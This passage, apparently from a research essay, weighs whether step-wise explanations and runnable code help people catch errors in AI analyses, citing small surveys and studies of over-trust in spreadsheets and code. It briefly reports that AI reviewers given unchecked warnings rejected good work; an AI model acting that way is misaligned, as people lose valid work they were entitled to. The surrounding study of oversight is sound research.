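The closest test of these ideas is a second survey by Virk and Liu, in which 18 professionals read explanations divided into clear steps. Eight of the nine who saw just the steps noticed that the AI had tested only one price, compared with five of ten in the first survey. Four of the nine who also saw two alternatives to each step noticed. The alternatives helped people find more flaws on four of the eight tasks, though not usually the flaws that the alternatives pointed to. These groups are too small to show which format is best.

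Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of whether assumption lists, small languages or sensitivity runs help people find more errors. Guo and colleagues found that unchecked warnings made AI reviewers reject good work, which gives some reason to prefer sensitivity runs to a bare list of worries.

### Does working code earn too much trust?

A person may trust an answer more because it came from a program that ran, even if nobody has checked the data or the question. Research on spreadsheets, which nearly always produce a number, suggests that this danger is real. Panko reports that every study of people's confidence in spreadsheets has found overconfidence. Reviewers also passed most of the immigration analyses that reached opposite conclusions.

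*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) points the other way. It describes an experiment that tracked reviewers' eyes as they looked for planted faults in code, some of it labelled as AI-generated. As the title indicates, the label led them to spend more time on the code but didn't change how closely they examined it. But this measures the effect of knowing that an AI wrote the code, not whether people trust code because it runs. Nobody appears to have tested that directly by giving people the same wrong answer in prose, with code, and with code they could run, and comparing how many accepted it.

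The best reply to the objection is that people also trust prose more than they should. Virk and Liu cite research showing that explanations make people rely more on an AI's recommendations even when the explanations are wrong. With a program, one sceptic can find an error and show it to everyone else, as Herndon did with the growth spreadsheet. That reply fails if nobody checks the program, and by April 2026 nobody was reviewing almost a third of the pull requests at the company that He and colleagues studied.

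An agent can reduce the risk by reporting what someone has checked instead of saying that the code ran successfully. For the shop, it could write: "The total matches the bank's records. Nobody has confirmed that 'average' means the median."
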